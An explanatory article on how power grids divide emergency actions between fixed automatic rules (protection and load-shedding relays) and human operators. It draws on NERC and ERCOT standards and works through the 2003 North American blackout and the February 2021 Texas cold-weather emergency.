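# Hard override rules and human escalation in the automated control of critical infrastructure

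## What does it mean to act by fixed rule or to ask a person first?

Automatic equipment does most of the second-by-second work of running a power grid, and a small control-room staff does the rest. In an emergency, the equipment carries out some actions at once, following rules that engineers wrote months or years earlier. Other actions wait for a human operator to assess the situation and decide. Aircraft and nuclear plants divide emergency decisions in a similar way. Anyone who hands part of the control to an AI system has to decide again which actions should follow a fixed rule and which should wait for a person.

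One such decision arises when a large power station breaks down on a hot afternoon and the frequency of the grid begins to fall. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, nominally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe, and it falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply. If it falls far enough, other power stations disconnect themselves and the whole region may lose power. Disconnecting one district immediately would stop the fall.

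An underfrequency load shedding relay acts by fixed rule. It measures frequency in a substation and opens a circuit breaker when the frequency falls to a value that engineers have set, cutting power to the district. According to *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), such relays interrupt their share of customers within seconds, or fractions of a second, of the frequency reaching that value. The operator learns of it from an alarm after the district has lost power.

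Alternatively, software can ask the operator to make the same decision. A message on the screen names the district and the amount of load, and the operator may approve the cut, refuse it or choose another district. She can check whether the frequency reading is sound, and she may know that the hospital in that district has its backup generator in pieces for repair, which no relay setting takes into account. But this takes time. NERC notes that control-room systems typically collect their measurements every two to six seconds, so the readings she sees are already slightly old. In one event that NERC plots, the loss of a generating unit in western North America, frequency reached its lowest point after about ten seconds.

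The relay applies a hard override rule, which is a condition and an action that engineers fix in advance. When the condition holds, the relay takes the action without waiting for anyone's approval, and the action takes precedence over other commands. The message is an escalation, in which the automated system refers a decision to a human operator, who may approve, refuse or change the proposed action. Both methods rely on human judgement. The engineers who set the relay had time to study a whole class of emergencies, but they could not know the circumstances of this one. The operator judges this one emergency knowing those circumstances, with very little time to decide.

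### Four separate questions

Discussions of "human control" tend to run together four things that a designer has to settle one by one.

- Who starts the action?
- Who can stop it?
- Whose command prevails if two commands conflict?
- What happens if nobody answers?

The usual labels for human oversight cover only some of these four questions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes a human on the loop from a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. Under full automation, the system acts without routine human involvement. The table compares these three arrangements on the four questions.

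| Arrangement | Who starts the action? | Who can stop it? | Whose command prevails? | What happens on silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The system | Nobody, in the time available | The system's | No question goes out, and the action happens |
| Human on the loop | The system | The supervising person | Usually the person's, but the label does not settle it | The action goes ahead |
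| Human in the loop | The person, by approving a proposal | The same person, by refusing | Usually the person's, but the label does not settle it | Nothing happens |

The default on silence, shown in the last column, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose a system asks an operator to approve a cut and gives her twenty seconds to answer. If the system does nothing when she stays silent, she is in the loop. If it goes ahead, she is on the loop with a twenty-second veto, even though the message on her screen may be identical. A description that mentions the request for approval but not the default therefore omits what matters most when the operator is busy with something else.

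Being on the loop can also be a formality. *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, from the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, argues that many autonomous systems often act too fast for a person to intervene. The person assigned to stop the system then cannot do so in practice. The operator who supervises the frequency relay in the example is in this position. She can help by reconnecting the district afterwards, but she cannot prevent the cut.

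"Human in the loop" also means different things in different fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human feedback can help train a model. According to IEEE's *Human In The Loop*, the phrase in machine learning typically covers people who label data or review a model's output. A company could truthfully say that its grid software has humans in the loop in this sense even if the software opens breakers without anyone's approval. Only the sense in which a human authorises actions is useful for emergency decisions. It is also the closest to what happens when an AI agent, a system that plans steps and carries them out with software tools, stops to ask its user for permission.

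Sharma and Pursiainen add a fourth mode, human in command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, and the system works inside them. This mode mainly concerns who writes the rules, so it can coexist with the other three. The engineers who set the frequency relay are in command of it, although nobody is in the loop when it trips. Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as complementary and expect one system to switch between them or run several at once. They assign the fastest stabilising actions to full automation, because people are too slow, and the restoration of service to a human in the loop. In the example, a relay would therefore cut off the district and a person would decide when to reconnect it.

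Full automation also differs from a hard override rule. A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, may act without human involvement yet follow no condition that anyone could read beforehand. A system can therefore be fully automated even if nobody could have predicted its actions.

### Who overrides whom

In much writing on AI oversight, "override" means that a person countermands a machine. Mitchell and colleagues use it this way when they define human oversight to include overriding an automated system's behaviour. In "hard override rule", however, the rule takes precedence over something else, and the phrase is ambiguous unless the writer specifies what that is.

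A fixed rule may override the operator, an AI controller, or both. A relay that protects a transformer overrides the operator. It disconnects the transformer when the current is dangerous, even if the operator wants it in service, and if the operator closes the breaker while the fault persists, the relay opens it again. A limiter on software that adjusts a battery's output may override only the software. It blocks any command beyond a safe value, but the operator can switch it off. If the rule binds both, neither the software nor the operator can exceed the limit, and only the engineers responsible for the setting can change it.

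A rule that binds only the AI distributes power very differently from one that also binds the human operator, and official language does not always distinguish the two. Sharma and Pursiainen report that the European Union's AI Act calls, where relevant, for built-in operational constraints that the AI system cannot itself override. Whether the operator can override them is a separate choice, and the arguments for constraining the AI do not carry over to the operator. Someone may distrust a new controller enough to want a fixed limit on it and still want an experienced operator to be able to lift that limit.

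### Frequency, voltage and cascades

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators have to supply power at the moment customers use it. NERC compares the grid to a water utility, where pumps fill the tanks, customers empty them, and the water level shows whether the two are in balance. The water level corresponds to the grid's frequency. Frequency is the same everywhere on a connected grid, apart from brief differences during a disturbance, because the generators turn in step. When demand exceeds supply, they all slow down together, so a relay far from the failed power station measures the same fall in frequency.

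When a power station drops out, the grid's frequency takes time to fall because the heavy rotating machines still connected release some of their stored energy, called inertia, to the grid and slow down as they do so. The more inertia a grid has, the more slowly its frequency falls and the more time there is for other measures. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronic inverters, so they do not provide inertia in the same way, though their controls can imitate it with varying success.

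Next, the generators' governors raise output in response to the drop in frequency. Governors are automatic speed controls, which NERC likens to the cruise control of a car. They work within milliseconds to seconds, much faster than any operator, and stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to normal. Central control software and human dispatchers do that over the following minutes by adjusting generation. Load shedding is the safety net if inertia and governors are not enough.

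Frequency shows the balance of active power, the part of electric power that does useful work as heat, light or motion. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which does no net work and moves back and forth between sources and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. Motors and transformers absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Capacitors supply it, which raises the voltage, and generators can do either. Long transmission lines supply reactive power when they carry little load and absorb it when they carry a lot. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so one region can have a dangerous voltage while the grid frequency is normal. A rule that responds only to frequency does nothing in such a case.

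Low frequency on a power grid can make turbine blades vibrate until they crack, excessive voltage breaks down insulation, and too much current heats a line until it sags towards the trees. Owners therefore fit protection relays that disconnect equipment before damage occurs. But when one line disconnects, its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines. If those were already near their limits, their relays disconnect them as well. Disconnecting a generator to protect it likewise worsens the power shortage that endangered it.

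This is a cascade, which NERC defines as "the uncontrolled successive loss of System Elements" (reproduced in ps-wiki's *Cascading*). Cascades are awkward for any simple view of fixed rules because rules that each protect one machine can together bring down the grid, even when every relay in the chain works exactly as its engineers intended.

### False action and missed action

Any arrangement for emergencies can go wrong in two ways. A false action is one taken without need, as when the relay cuts off the district during a dip that the governors would have halted anyway. A missed action is one that was needed but came too late or not at all. Sharma and Pursiainen call the same two failures in AI systems errors of commission and omission.

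Protection engineers call the corresponding virtues dependability, which means that a relay operates when it should, and security, which means that it doesn't operate when it shouldn't. SEL (2007), a relay manufacturer, states in a white paper that maximum dependability and maximum security are not possible together, so a designer has to balance them. In the example, a relay set to trip at a frequency closer to normal will cut off customers in more harmless dips. If it is set lower, or waits longer to confirm the reading, it will sometimes trip too late.

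A second relay lets the designer make either missed actions or needless ones rarer, but the other kind of error becomes more common. Suppose, for illustration, that each relay fails to act in 1 in 100 real emergencies and acts needlessly in 1 in 100 harmless dips, and that the errors are independent. If either relay alone can cut off the district, the system misses only 1 in 10,000 emergencies, because both relays must fail, but it acts needlessly in about 2 in 100 harmless dips. If both relays must agree, it misses about 2 in 100 emergencies and acts needlessly in 1 in 10,000 harmless dips.

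Requiring human approval works like the arrangement in which both relays must agree. Suppose one of these relays only proposes a trip, and the operator rejects 90% of the needless proposals but also refuses, or answers too late, in 20% of the real emergencies. False actions fall from 1 in 100 dips to 1 in 1,000, while missed actions rise from 1 in 100 emergencies to about 21 in 100. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how realistic the 90% and 20% figures are. The benefit also shrinks if the operator relies on the same faulty measurement as the relay, because she will then tend to approve the needless proposals she should reject.

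Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* finds that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of reported protection relay errors in NERC's data. But WECC, the reliability body for western North America, rates failures to trip and slow trips during a fault as more severe in its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, because the fault stays on the system longer than the design allows and more distant equipment has to clear it. WECC counted six of these in the quarter. The pattern would fit a deliberate preference for dependability, with designers accepting many unnecessary trips to avoid a few serious failures to trip, though relays may also have more occasions to trip needlessly than to fail.

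Fixed rules can also fail because of human error. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers another of North America's six reliability regions, counted 133 cases in 2024 in which protection failed to operate, operated late or operated when not required, down from 277 in 2016. It attributes 39% of the cases over five years to human performance: wrong settings, faulty logic or design, and mistakes that staff left behind after installation or maintenance, such as an open test switch. In one 2024 case, a mistake of this last kind stopped protection from disconnecting a generator during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. The mistake came from earlier work on the equipment, not from an operator's response to the fault.

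## How do grid operators handle emergencies now?

A grid emergency can unfold in seconds, as when a large generator breaks down, or build over hours, as when a cold spell raises demand while power stations freeze. System operators, the organisations that keep a grid in balance and staff its control rooms, prepare for both with several layers of defence, which differ in speed and in who decides.

Texas is a convenient example because its system operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), publishes the manuals its control room uses. The Texas grid has only limited links to neighbouring grids, so it must correct most imbalances itself.

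### Generators and paid customers

The governors respond first. Each adjusts its generator's output in proportion to the change in frequency at its own plant, without instruction from a control room. People decide beforehand how much of this response to keep ready. In its manual for the real-time desk operator, ERCOT (2025) requires at least 1,150 MW of its main class of fast reserve to come from generators.

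If frequency keeps falling, other reserves switch in at fixed frequencies. Batteries and some customers respond at 59.85 Hz, hydroelectric units held on standby at 59.80 Hz, and large customers with their own underfrequency relays at 59.70 Hz. ERCOT pays these large customers for the right to cut them off, so they have in effect approved the cut in advance by contract. ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026) counts both customers with such relays and generators with governors as capacity that can respond immediately to the loss of a power station.

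### Protection relays and remedial action schemes

A protection relay responds to conditions at one piece of equipment. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, the current jumps, and the relays at the two ends of the line typically open their breakers in about a tenth of a second. The owner's engineers chose the relay settings, and nobody in a control room can stop the breakers from opening.

System operators limit the relay settings that owners may choose, so that generators stay connected as long as they safely can. ERCOT's *Section 2* (2022), the part of its operating guide on system operations, gives the limits for Texas, cited here from the August 2026 edition. For most conventional generators, frequency relays may not trip the generator above 59.4 Hz. At 59.4 Hz they must wait at least nine minutes, at 58.4 Hz at least 30 seconds, and at 58.0 Hz at least two seconds. At 57.5 Hz they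 may trip it immediately.

Solar, wind and battery plants come under separate rules. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, lists a new standard for these plants, PRC-029-1, effective 1 October 2026. The standard requires owners to show that their plants can stay connected through disturbances in voltage and frequency.

Control-room staff try to keep the relays from having to act. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026), which updates the transmission desk's manual from 1 September 2026, uses a "relay loadability rating", a limit on a line's loading that reflects where its relay could trip. Software continually simulates the failure of individual lines and generators. If it finds that a failure would push a line to 95–98% of this rating, the operator has to check the data and then reduce the flow. This gives the operator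 time to remove an overload before the relay could trip.

A remedial action scheme covers a wider area. Suppose that two lines carry power out of a valley full of wind farms, and that either would overload if the other failed. A scheme can detect the loss of one line and immediately disconnect some of the wind farms before the second line trips. Engineers have to foresee the event and choose the response long before it happens. ERCOT's alarm display shows operators whether a scheme is in service, but an operator does not approve the action when the line fails.

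Because such a scheme can disconnect a lot of equipment at once, it needs more outside scrutiny than an ordinary relay. Under NERC's standard PRC-012-2, in force since January 2021, the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid, must approve each new or modified scheme. Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, and owners must test that it works at least every six years, or every twelve if its possible impact is limited. Coyne gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first round of six-yearly tests.

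ERCOT also keeps written plans that its operators carry out themselves during similar events. Under the manual, operators must check whether an automatic scheme or one of these plans already covers an overload before they redirect power to relieve it.

### Automatic load shedding

If all this fails to stop the fall in frequency, relays start to cut off ordinary customers. In Texas, at least 25% of the load must be behind such relays at all times. The table shows the minimum total share of load that each transmission company must have shed by the time frequency reaches each stage. The middle column shows the requirements in force in August 2026, and the right-hand column shows those due to replace them no earlier than 1 October 2026, once ERCOT had implemented the change.

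| Frequency | Total load shed, August 2026 | Total load shed, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 59.1 Hz | 5% | 10% |
| 58.9 Hz | 15% | 15% |
| 58.7 Hz | 15% | 20% |
| 58.5 Hz | 25% | 25% |

The older scheme has only three steps, two of them 10%, so five equal steps should reduce the risk of cutting off far more customers than the shortage requires. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) records a second change, a minimum delay of six cycles, or a tenth of a second, so that a relay will not trip on a very brief dip. The maximum delay is 30 cycles, and the relay and breaker may take another ten to operate. Customers therefore lose power at most two-thirds of a second after frequency reaches the set value and stays there.

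A staged scheme has a weakness if frequency stops falling just before it reaches the next stage. At 59.35 Hz, frequency is too high for the first stage to operate but low enough for generators' own relays to start their nine-minute count. Texas has supplementary "anti-stall" relays for this case. They shed 1.5% of load if frequency stays at or below 59.5 Hz for 90 seconds, a total of 3% after 120 seconds and 4.5% after 150. They were optional in August 2026, but the pending rules would make them compulsory.

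Planning engineers choose the stages. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, the standard known as PRC-006-5, makes a planning coordinator in each area responsible for the design. The coordinator must show by simulation that the programme copes with an imbalance of up to 25%, which the standard defines as

imbalance = (load − generation) / load.

A region that uses 60,000 MW and suddenly has only 45,000 MW of generation is at this limit. In the simulation, frequency must stay between a lower and an upper curve for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. The upper curve matters because relays that shed too much load drive frequency too high, which may trip generators. The coordinator repeats the assessment at least every five years. If part of the grid separates from the rest and its frequency falls far enough to set off the relays, the coordinator has a year to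 assess how they performed.

The European Union has comparable rules in its 2017 network code on electricity emergency and restoration. In continental Europe, relays must start disconnecting load at 49 Hz, beginning with 5% of the national total. By 48 Hz they must have disconnected 45%, give or take seven percentage points, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. Texas starts when frequency is about 1.2% below nominal, compared with 2% in Europe, and plans to disconnect a much smaller total. Texas is also introducing an intentional delay, whereas companies under the European code must avoid any delay beyond the time the relay and breaker need to operate.

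In undervoltage load shedding, relays disconnect some customers when voltage falls too low. Because low voltage is usually a local problem, planners choose the relays' locations and settings to suit the area. The 2015 text of NERC's *Undervoltage Load Shedding* requires planners who develop such a programme to evaluate it, but does not require every area to have one. These relays do not help when voltage is too high, which was the problem in the Iberian blackout of 2025.

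### The operator's own measures

Control-room staff do most of their emergency work before customers notice anything. They usually use redispatch, telling some generators to produce more and others less so that less power flows over an endangered line. At ERCOT, this starts when simulation software shows that some failure would load a line to about 98% of its emergency rating. The operator first checks whether the measured flows match those in the software and whether the simulated failure makes sense for the current state of the grid. If the data are wrong, under the manual she must call an engineer and not redispatch. If the data are right and at least one generator can change the flow on the line enough, she activates a limit in the dispatch program, which calculates new outputs for the generators. If the problem cannot wait for the program's next run, she starts one by hand.

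This is an everyday example of escalation. Software finds the problem and calculates the remedy, but a human operator decides whether to believe the finding. This works because the failure has not happened yet and the operator has minutes to decide.

A general shortage of power calls for other measures. An attachment to the NERC standard EOP-011 defines three energy emergency alert levels, which the reliability coordinator declares:

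- At level 1, all available generation is in use and the area may struggle to keep its required reserves.
- At level 2, the area can no longer meet its expected needs and turns to measures that reduce demand.
- At level 3, disconnection of firm load is imminent or in progress.

MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 1)* defines firm load as demand that the supplier must serve except when reliability is threatened. MRO, the Midwest Reliability Organization, oversees reliability in much of central North America.

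The demand-side measures vary in how much choice they leave to customers. Households and businesses can ignore a public appeal to use less electricity. In a voltage reduction, the distribution company lowers the voltage slightly, so many appliances draw less power. A later edition of ERCOT's procedures (ERCOT, 2026) also lists emergency imports from the neighbouring grid at level 2, and orders to certain customers with their own generators to cut consumption or run on backup power.

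ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has been developing software called the "Large Load Curtailment Manager" that would let it tell certain very large consumers to use less power when it expects supply to be tight. It aimed to have a first version by June 2026, subject to approval of the market rules.

If frequency stays low without collapsing, the real-time manual sets out a sequence based on the time it has spent below 59.91 Hz.

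| Time below 59.91 Hz | Main steps for the operator |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Call generators that produce less than instructed; raise the dispatch target; call up slower reserves if no output is left to raise |
| 15 minutes | May declare level 2; reduce exports; disconnect paid customers by instruction |
| 20 minutes | May declare level 3 |
| 25 minutes | Declare level 3 and arrange to shed firm load |

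The operator may also declare level 3 immediately if frequency settles below 59.8 Hz. The wording changes from "may" at 20 minutes to an instruction at 25, so she has less discretion over whether to shed load as the emergency goes on. Waiting 25 minutes would be far too long at 59.3 Hz, so relays respond to deviations that large in less than a second, while people handle small ones that persist.

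### From the control room to the breaker

In manual load shedding, the reliability coordinator or the balancing authority (the organisation that matches supply and demand in an area) usually makes the first decision. ERCOT performs both roles in Texas. In the process that MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)* describes, the coordinator uses a real-time model to calculate how many megawatts to shed, then divides the total among the member companies by percentages agreed in advance. If the total is 2,000 MW and a company's share is 6%, its operator must shed 120 MW.

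That operator typically has a program that lists the circuits in her company's plan and shows whether each is in service and how much load it is carrying. She selects enough circuits to make up 120 MW and confirms the command, and the breakers open. If the shortage lasts, the program can rotate the cuts, reconnecting one group of circuits and disconnecting another after a set time. She reports the amount actually shed, perhaps 117 MW, and the coordinator adds up the reports to see whether the total is enough.

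When an order arrives through an electronic system, the recipient confirms receipt there. Spoken orders follow a procedure called three-part communication. The sender gives the instruction, the recipient repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the instruction again. ERCOT's standard scripts include the sentence "Please repeat this back to me." Both sides can then catch an error, such as "fifteen" heard as "fifty", before anyone opens a breaker. When ERCOT deploys one type of fast reserve by telephone, the provider's ten-minute limit starts only after ERCOT's operator has acknowledged a correct repetition, so the few seconds spent repeating the order don't count against the limit.

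The real-time manual authorises the operator who starts this process to act "without delay", including by shedding firm load "without obtaining approval from higher-level personnel". ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2004* (2025) uses the same words for another desk. Under the transmission manual, she can also direct the operation of breakers, switches and voltage equipment on other companies' lines. If an instruction conflicts with a restriction that an owner has placed on equipment to protect it, however, ERCOT must honour the restriction.

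This authority matters because requiring a manager to approve the cut would add a second escalation to the first. It also lets one person on shift cut off many thousands of customers. Scrutiny comes afterwards, as ERCOT's manuals require the operator to log her actions and MRO notes strict reporting duties after any load shedding.

Operators can also shed load locally, when one line or transformer is overloaded and no redispatch will help. MRO's *When manual load shedding is necessary* explains that they sometimes cut a small amount of load in advance, to avoid a larger cut if another piece of equipment fails. Only cutting circuits in the affected area helps, so operators may be unable to rotate the outages, and the same customers may stay without power until conditions improve. RTO Insider's news page *energy emergency alert (EEA)* reports a small local event in Baltimore on 11 August 2025,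 which took 20 MW offline for about half an hour after equipment failed at a substation.

How well the chain works depends on practice. Writing for MRO, employees of utilities and a regional grid operator attribute its members' quick load shedding during the cold spell of February 2021 to regular drills. They acknowledge that those operators had considerable warning. They expect the same speed in a sudden emergency, which is plausible, but they give no example of one.

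### EOP-011-4 and the competition for circuits

NERC's standard EOP-011-4 governs the plans behind such orders. It requires each transmission operator to have a plan for shedding load manually that it can carry out fast enough for the emergency. The plan must minimise the use of circuits that serve critical loads or belong to automatic load-shedding programmes. The operator may use the automatic circuits for manual shedding only where system conditions warrant it.

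The standard took effect on 1 October 2024, but some of its duties start later. Coyne gives 1 April 2027 as the start date for protecting critical loads during automatic load shedding, and for identifying and prioritising critical gas facilities. From that date, the distribution companies and line owners that help with load shedding must also have their own plans. Camacho, in *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*, notes that transmission operators must identify and notify these companies every year.

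EOP-011-4 and PRC-006-5 both appear to remain in force in late 2026. Coyne's list of future standards included no successor to either in late August 2026, although WECC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* contains a draft of PRC-006-6.

Gas facilities need special treatment because many gas wells, processing plants and compressors run on electricity, and many power stations run on gas. An operator who cuts off a compressor to save power may lose a power station. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves NERC's standards in the United States, gave this reason in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP–011–4 and TOP–002–5*. In Texas, the state Public Utility Commission's *Critical Natural Gas Guidance* requires utilities to prioritise critical gas facilities but lets them choose between those and other critical loads, such as hospitals.

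Each circuit protected from shedding leaves fewer to share the outages. Suppose a company serves 1,000 MW. Underfrequency relays cover 250 MW, and another 350 MW is on circuits that serve hospitals, gas facilities and other critical loads, and often ordinary homes as well. That leaves 400 MW for manual shedding. If the company has to shed 100 MW, it can divide the 400 MW into four groups and cut off each for a quarter of the time. If it has to shed 200 MW, each customer in the pool loses power half the time. If it has to shed all 400 MW, it can no longer rotate the outages, and the same customers stay without power until the order is lifted.

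The company could also use its relay circuits, but then it would have less automatic protection if frequency suddenly fell. NERC's *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads* (2022) reports that this conflict became acute in the Texas emergency of 2021, when some operators ran out of other circuits. It also explains that as a company sheds load by hand from circuits without relays, the relay circuits make up a growing share of the remaining load. In the example, after a cut of 400 MW they account for 250 of the remaining 600 MW, or 42%. Several companies reported shares of up to 60% in 2021. If the relays had then operated, they could have cut off so much load that frequency overshot and made the grid unstable.

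NERC recommends letting operators use the surplus. The company in the example needs relays on only 150 MW, which is 25% of its remaining 600 MW, so with its coordinator's permission it could add 100 MW of relay circuits to the manual pool and rotate the cuts again, provided it can measure the load on those circuits in real time. Texas has changed its rules to allow this. NERC also recommends ranking critical loads, since some can go several hours without power and need protection only in a long emergency.

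### Where fixed rules stop

Fixed rules govern the fastest emergency responses, while people handle the slower ones. The European network code makes the same division in its requirements for a system defence plan. Each transmission company must have automatic schemes against low frequency, high frequency and voltage collapse, as well as staff procedures for matters such as overloaded lines, help from neighbouring grids and manual disconnection of customers.

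Human operators also follow written rules. ERCOT's manuals consist largely of conditions and the steps to take when each one occurs. Under the manuals, though, the step numbers don't set a required order, and operators may reorder steps, skip some or take other action based on what they know.

The need for speed does not explain every choice between relays and operators. The anti-stall relays wait at least 90 seconds, which might be long enough for an operator with a prepared command to make the same cut, yet Texas leaves it to the relays. Below 58.5 Hz, where the standard stages are exhausted, the operating guide instead leaves further steps to ERCOT, apart from optional relays that owners may set at 58.0 Hz or lower. The operator then has almost no time to act, because at 58.4 Hz generators' own relays may begin disconnecting the generators after 30 seconds.

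Reconnection is again largely up to people. After underfrequency relays cut off customers, a distribution company may restore some and disconnect others in their place to share the burden. It may not reduce the total load disconnected without ERCOT's approval.

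## What did automatic systems and operators each do in three major grid emergencies?

Three large emergencies tested the division of work between relays and people. On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had about an hour to prevent a blackout but did not know that their grid was in trouble. In Texas on 15 February 2021, operators had only minutes but saved the grid by manually cutting off enough customers. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, rising voltage brought down the grid in about 90 seconds, and the automatic load shedding responded only to frequency.

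### North America, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout affected eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the area had 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load. Some parts of the United States were without power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The trouble began on the network of FirstEnergy, which ran transmission lines around Cleveland and Akron in northern Ohio. The main events below, in local time, follow the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States* (2004).

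| Time | Event | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A generator near Cleveland disconnects, and the area loses a source of reactive power | Automatic |
| 14:14 | The alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stop working | Software failure |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree, and relays disconnect it | Automatic |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line does the same | Automatic |
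| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line does the same | Automatic |
| From 15:39 | Overloaded smaller lines around Akron disconnect one after another | Automatic |
| Until 16:05 | Nobody orders load shedding around Cleveland and Akron | Human |
| 16:05:57 | A relay disconnects the overloaded Sammis–Star line | Automatic |
| 16:06–16:13 | Relays disconnect lines and generators across the region | Automatic |

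FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall under its lines. When a line touched a tree, the relays correctly treated the contact as a short circuit and disconnected the line. The first of the three lines was carrying less than half its rated load when it touched a tree. Its power then shifted to the others, which grew hotter and sagged lower.

The operators did not notice any of this as it happened. The software that normally sounded an alarm when a line tripped had stopped working at 14:14 without alerting them, so the lack of new alarms looked normal. Computer staff restarted a failed server at 15:08 but did not check with the control room whether the alarms worked again. Other companies telephoned to report trouble, but the operators were slow to connect the reports.

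FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), could not see the problem clearly either. It had software that calculated the state of the grid every few minutes, but an analyst had turned off the automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to turn them back on. At 15:36, four minutes after the Hanna–Juniper line had gone out of service, MISO telephoned FirstEnergy to discuss what would happen if the line failed.

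By then, load shedding was the main remedy left. The Task Force's simulations indicated that cutting about 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have averted the wider blackout. That was about 2.5% of the load in the area that later lost power. Underfrequency relays could not make this cut because the whole eastern grid was still close to its normal frequency. The local problems were low voltage and overloaded lines, so an operator had to order the cut, but no operator knew it was needed.

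A relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line even though the line had no short circuit. The relay estimated the distance to a fault from the ratio of voltage to current, which drops sharply in a short circuit. Heavy loading and low voltage also reduce this ratio. If voltage is 10% below normal and current is 20% above it, the ratio falls by a quarter. Because the relay also served as a backup for faults on more distant equipment, engineers had set it to respond to a fairly small drop. The overload therefore lowered the ratio enough to trip the relay, as a distant fault would have.

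Over the next seven minutes, similar relays disconnected other heavily loaded lines, which spread the cascade, and many generators disconnected automatically to prevent equipment damage. Some automatic disconnections also helped contain the cascade. Most of New England kept its power after the lines linking it to New York disconnected.

In their covering letter to the final report, the Task Force's leaders told the two governments that the blackout could have been prevented.

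The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force grouped the causes under poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, poor tree trimming and poor diagnostic support from the reliability coordinators. Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators up to an hour to reduce the load. The Task Force supported a review of relays that could respond to an overload as if it were a fault, and studies of automatically shedding load when voltage is low. It recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

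### Texas, 15 February 2021

The Texas emergency developed during a night of extreme cold. Over about three hours from 10 p.m. on 14 February, the state lost roughly another 6,000 MW of generation, more than half of it because equipment froze. The times and frequencies below come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central* (2021), a joint report by the US energy regulator, FERC, and the reliability organisation, NERC.

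| Time (a.m.) | Frequency | Event | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | 59.958 Hz | ERCOT declares emergency level 1 and calls on 847 MW of contracted demand reductions | Human |
| 1:07 | 59.868 Hz | ERCOT declares level 2 and prepares to disconnect large contracted customers | Human |
| 1:20 | 59.944 Hz | ERCOT declares level 3 and orders 1,000 MW of load shedding | Human |
| 1:45 | 59.820 Hz | ERCOT orders 1,000 MW more, 2,000 MW in total | Human |
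| 1:50 | 59.496 Hz | ERCOT orders 3,000 MW more, 5,000 MW in total | Human |
| 1:51 | Below 59.4 Hz | Nine-minute timers start on generators' relays | Automatic |
| 1:54 | 59.304 Hz | Frequency reaches its lowest point, and relays cut off about 276 MW of load | Automatic |
| 1:55 | 59.306 Hz | ERCOT orders 3,500 MW more, 8,500 MW in total | Human |
| 2:00 | Rising | ERCOT orders 2,000 MW more, 10,500 MW in total | Human |

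ERCOT first ordered companies to cut off ordinary customers when frequency was only just below its normal range, still too high to trigger an underfrequency relay. Its reserves had dropped below the 1,430 MW minimum, so the grid could no longer absorb the loss of a large generator. The first cut brought frequency back to 60 Hz by 1:26, but more generators failed, and ERCOT had to order larger cuts within minutes of each other.

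Below 59.4 Hz, the main danger came from the generators' own protective relays, which would have disconnected about 17,000 MW if frequency had stayed there for nine minutes. It stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The loss would have been 28% of the roughly 60,400 MW that generators in Texas were producing. Planners design automatic load shedding for an imbalance of up to 25%, and FERC and NERC considered a total blackout possible.

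Press accounts disagree about whether automatic load shedding operated that night. According to FERC and NERC, it did, but only slightly. The first stage for ordinary customers was set at 59.3 Hz. The lowest recorded frequency was 59.304 Hz (59.302 Hz in some accounts), close enough to the setting that some relays tripped anyway. The large contracted customers had a separate threshold of 59.7 Hz, and ERCOT had already disconnected many of them by instruction.

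The orders took several minutes to take full effect. When ERCOT ordered the cut of 3,000 MW at 1:50, measured load was 61,469 MW. It was still above 61,300 MW at 1:55 but had fallen to 54,775 MW by 2:09. The small automatic cut may therefore have helped stop the fall in frequency, although FERC and NERC do not credit it with doing so. Frequency rose past 60 Hz at 2:02, and by 2:30 ERCOT had told companies to reconnect 1,500 MW.

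A better automatic rule could have left less for the operators to do. Texas has since introduced "anti-stall" relays, which are set at 59.5 Hz. Frequency fell to that level at about 1:50. If every transmission company had had these relays, they would have cut off nearly 2,800 MW by about 1:53, before frequency reached its lowest point. This is a rough calculation from the published frequencies, and it assumes the operators would have acted the same way.

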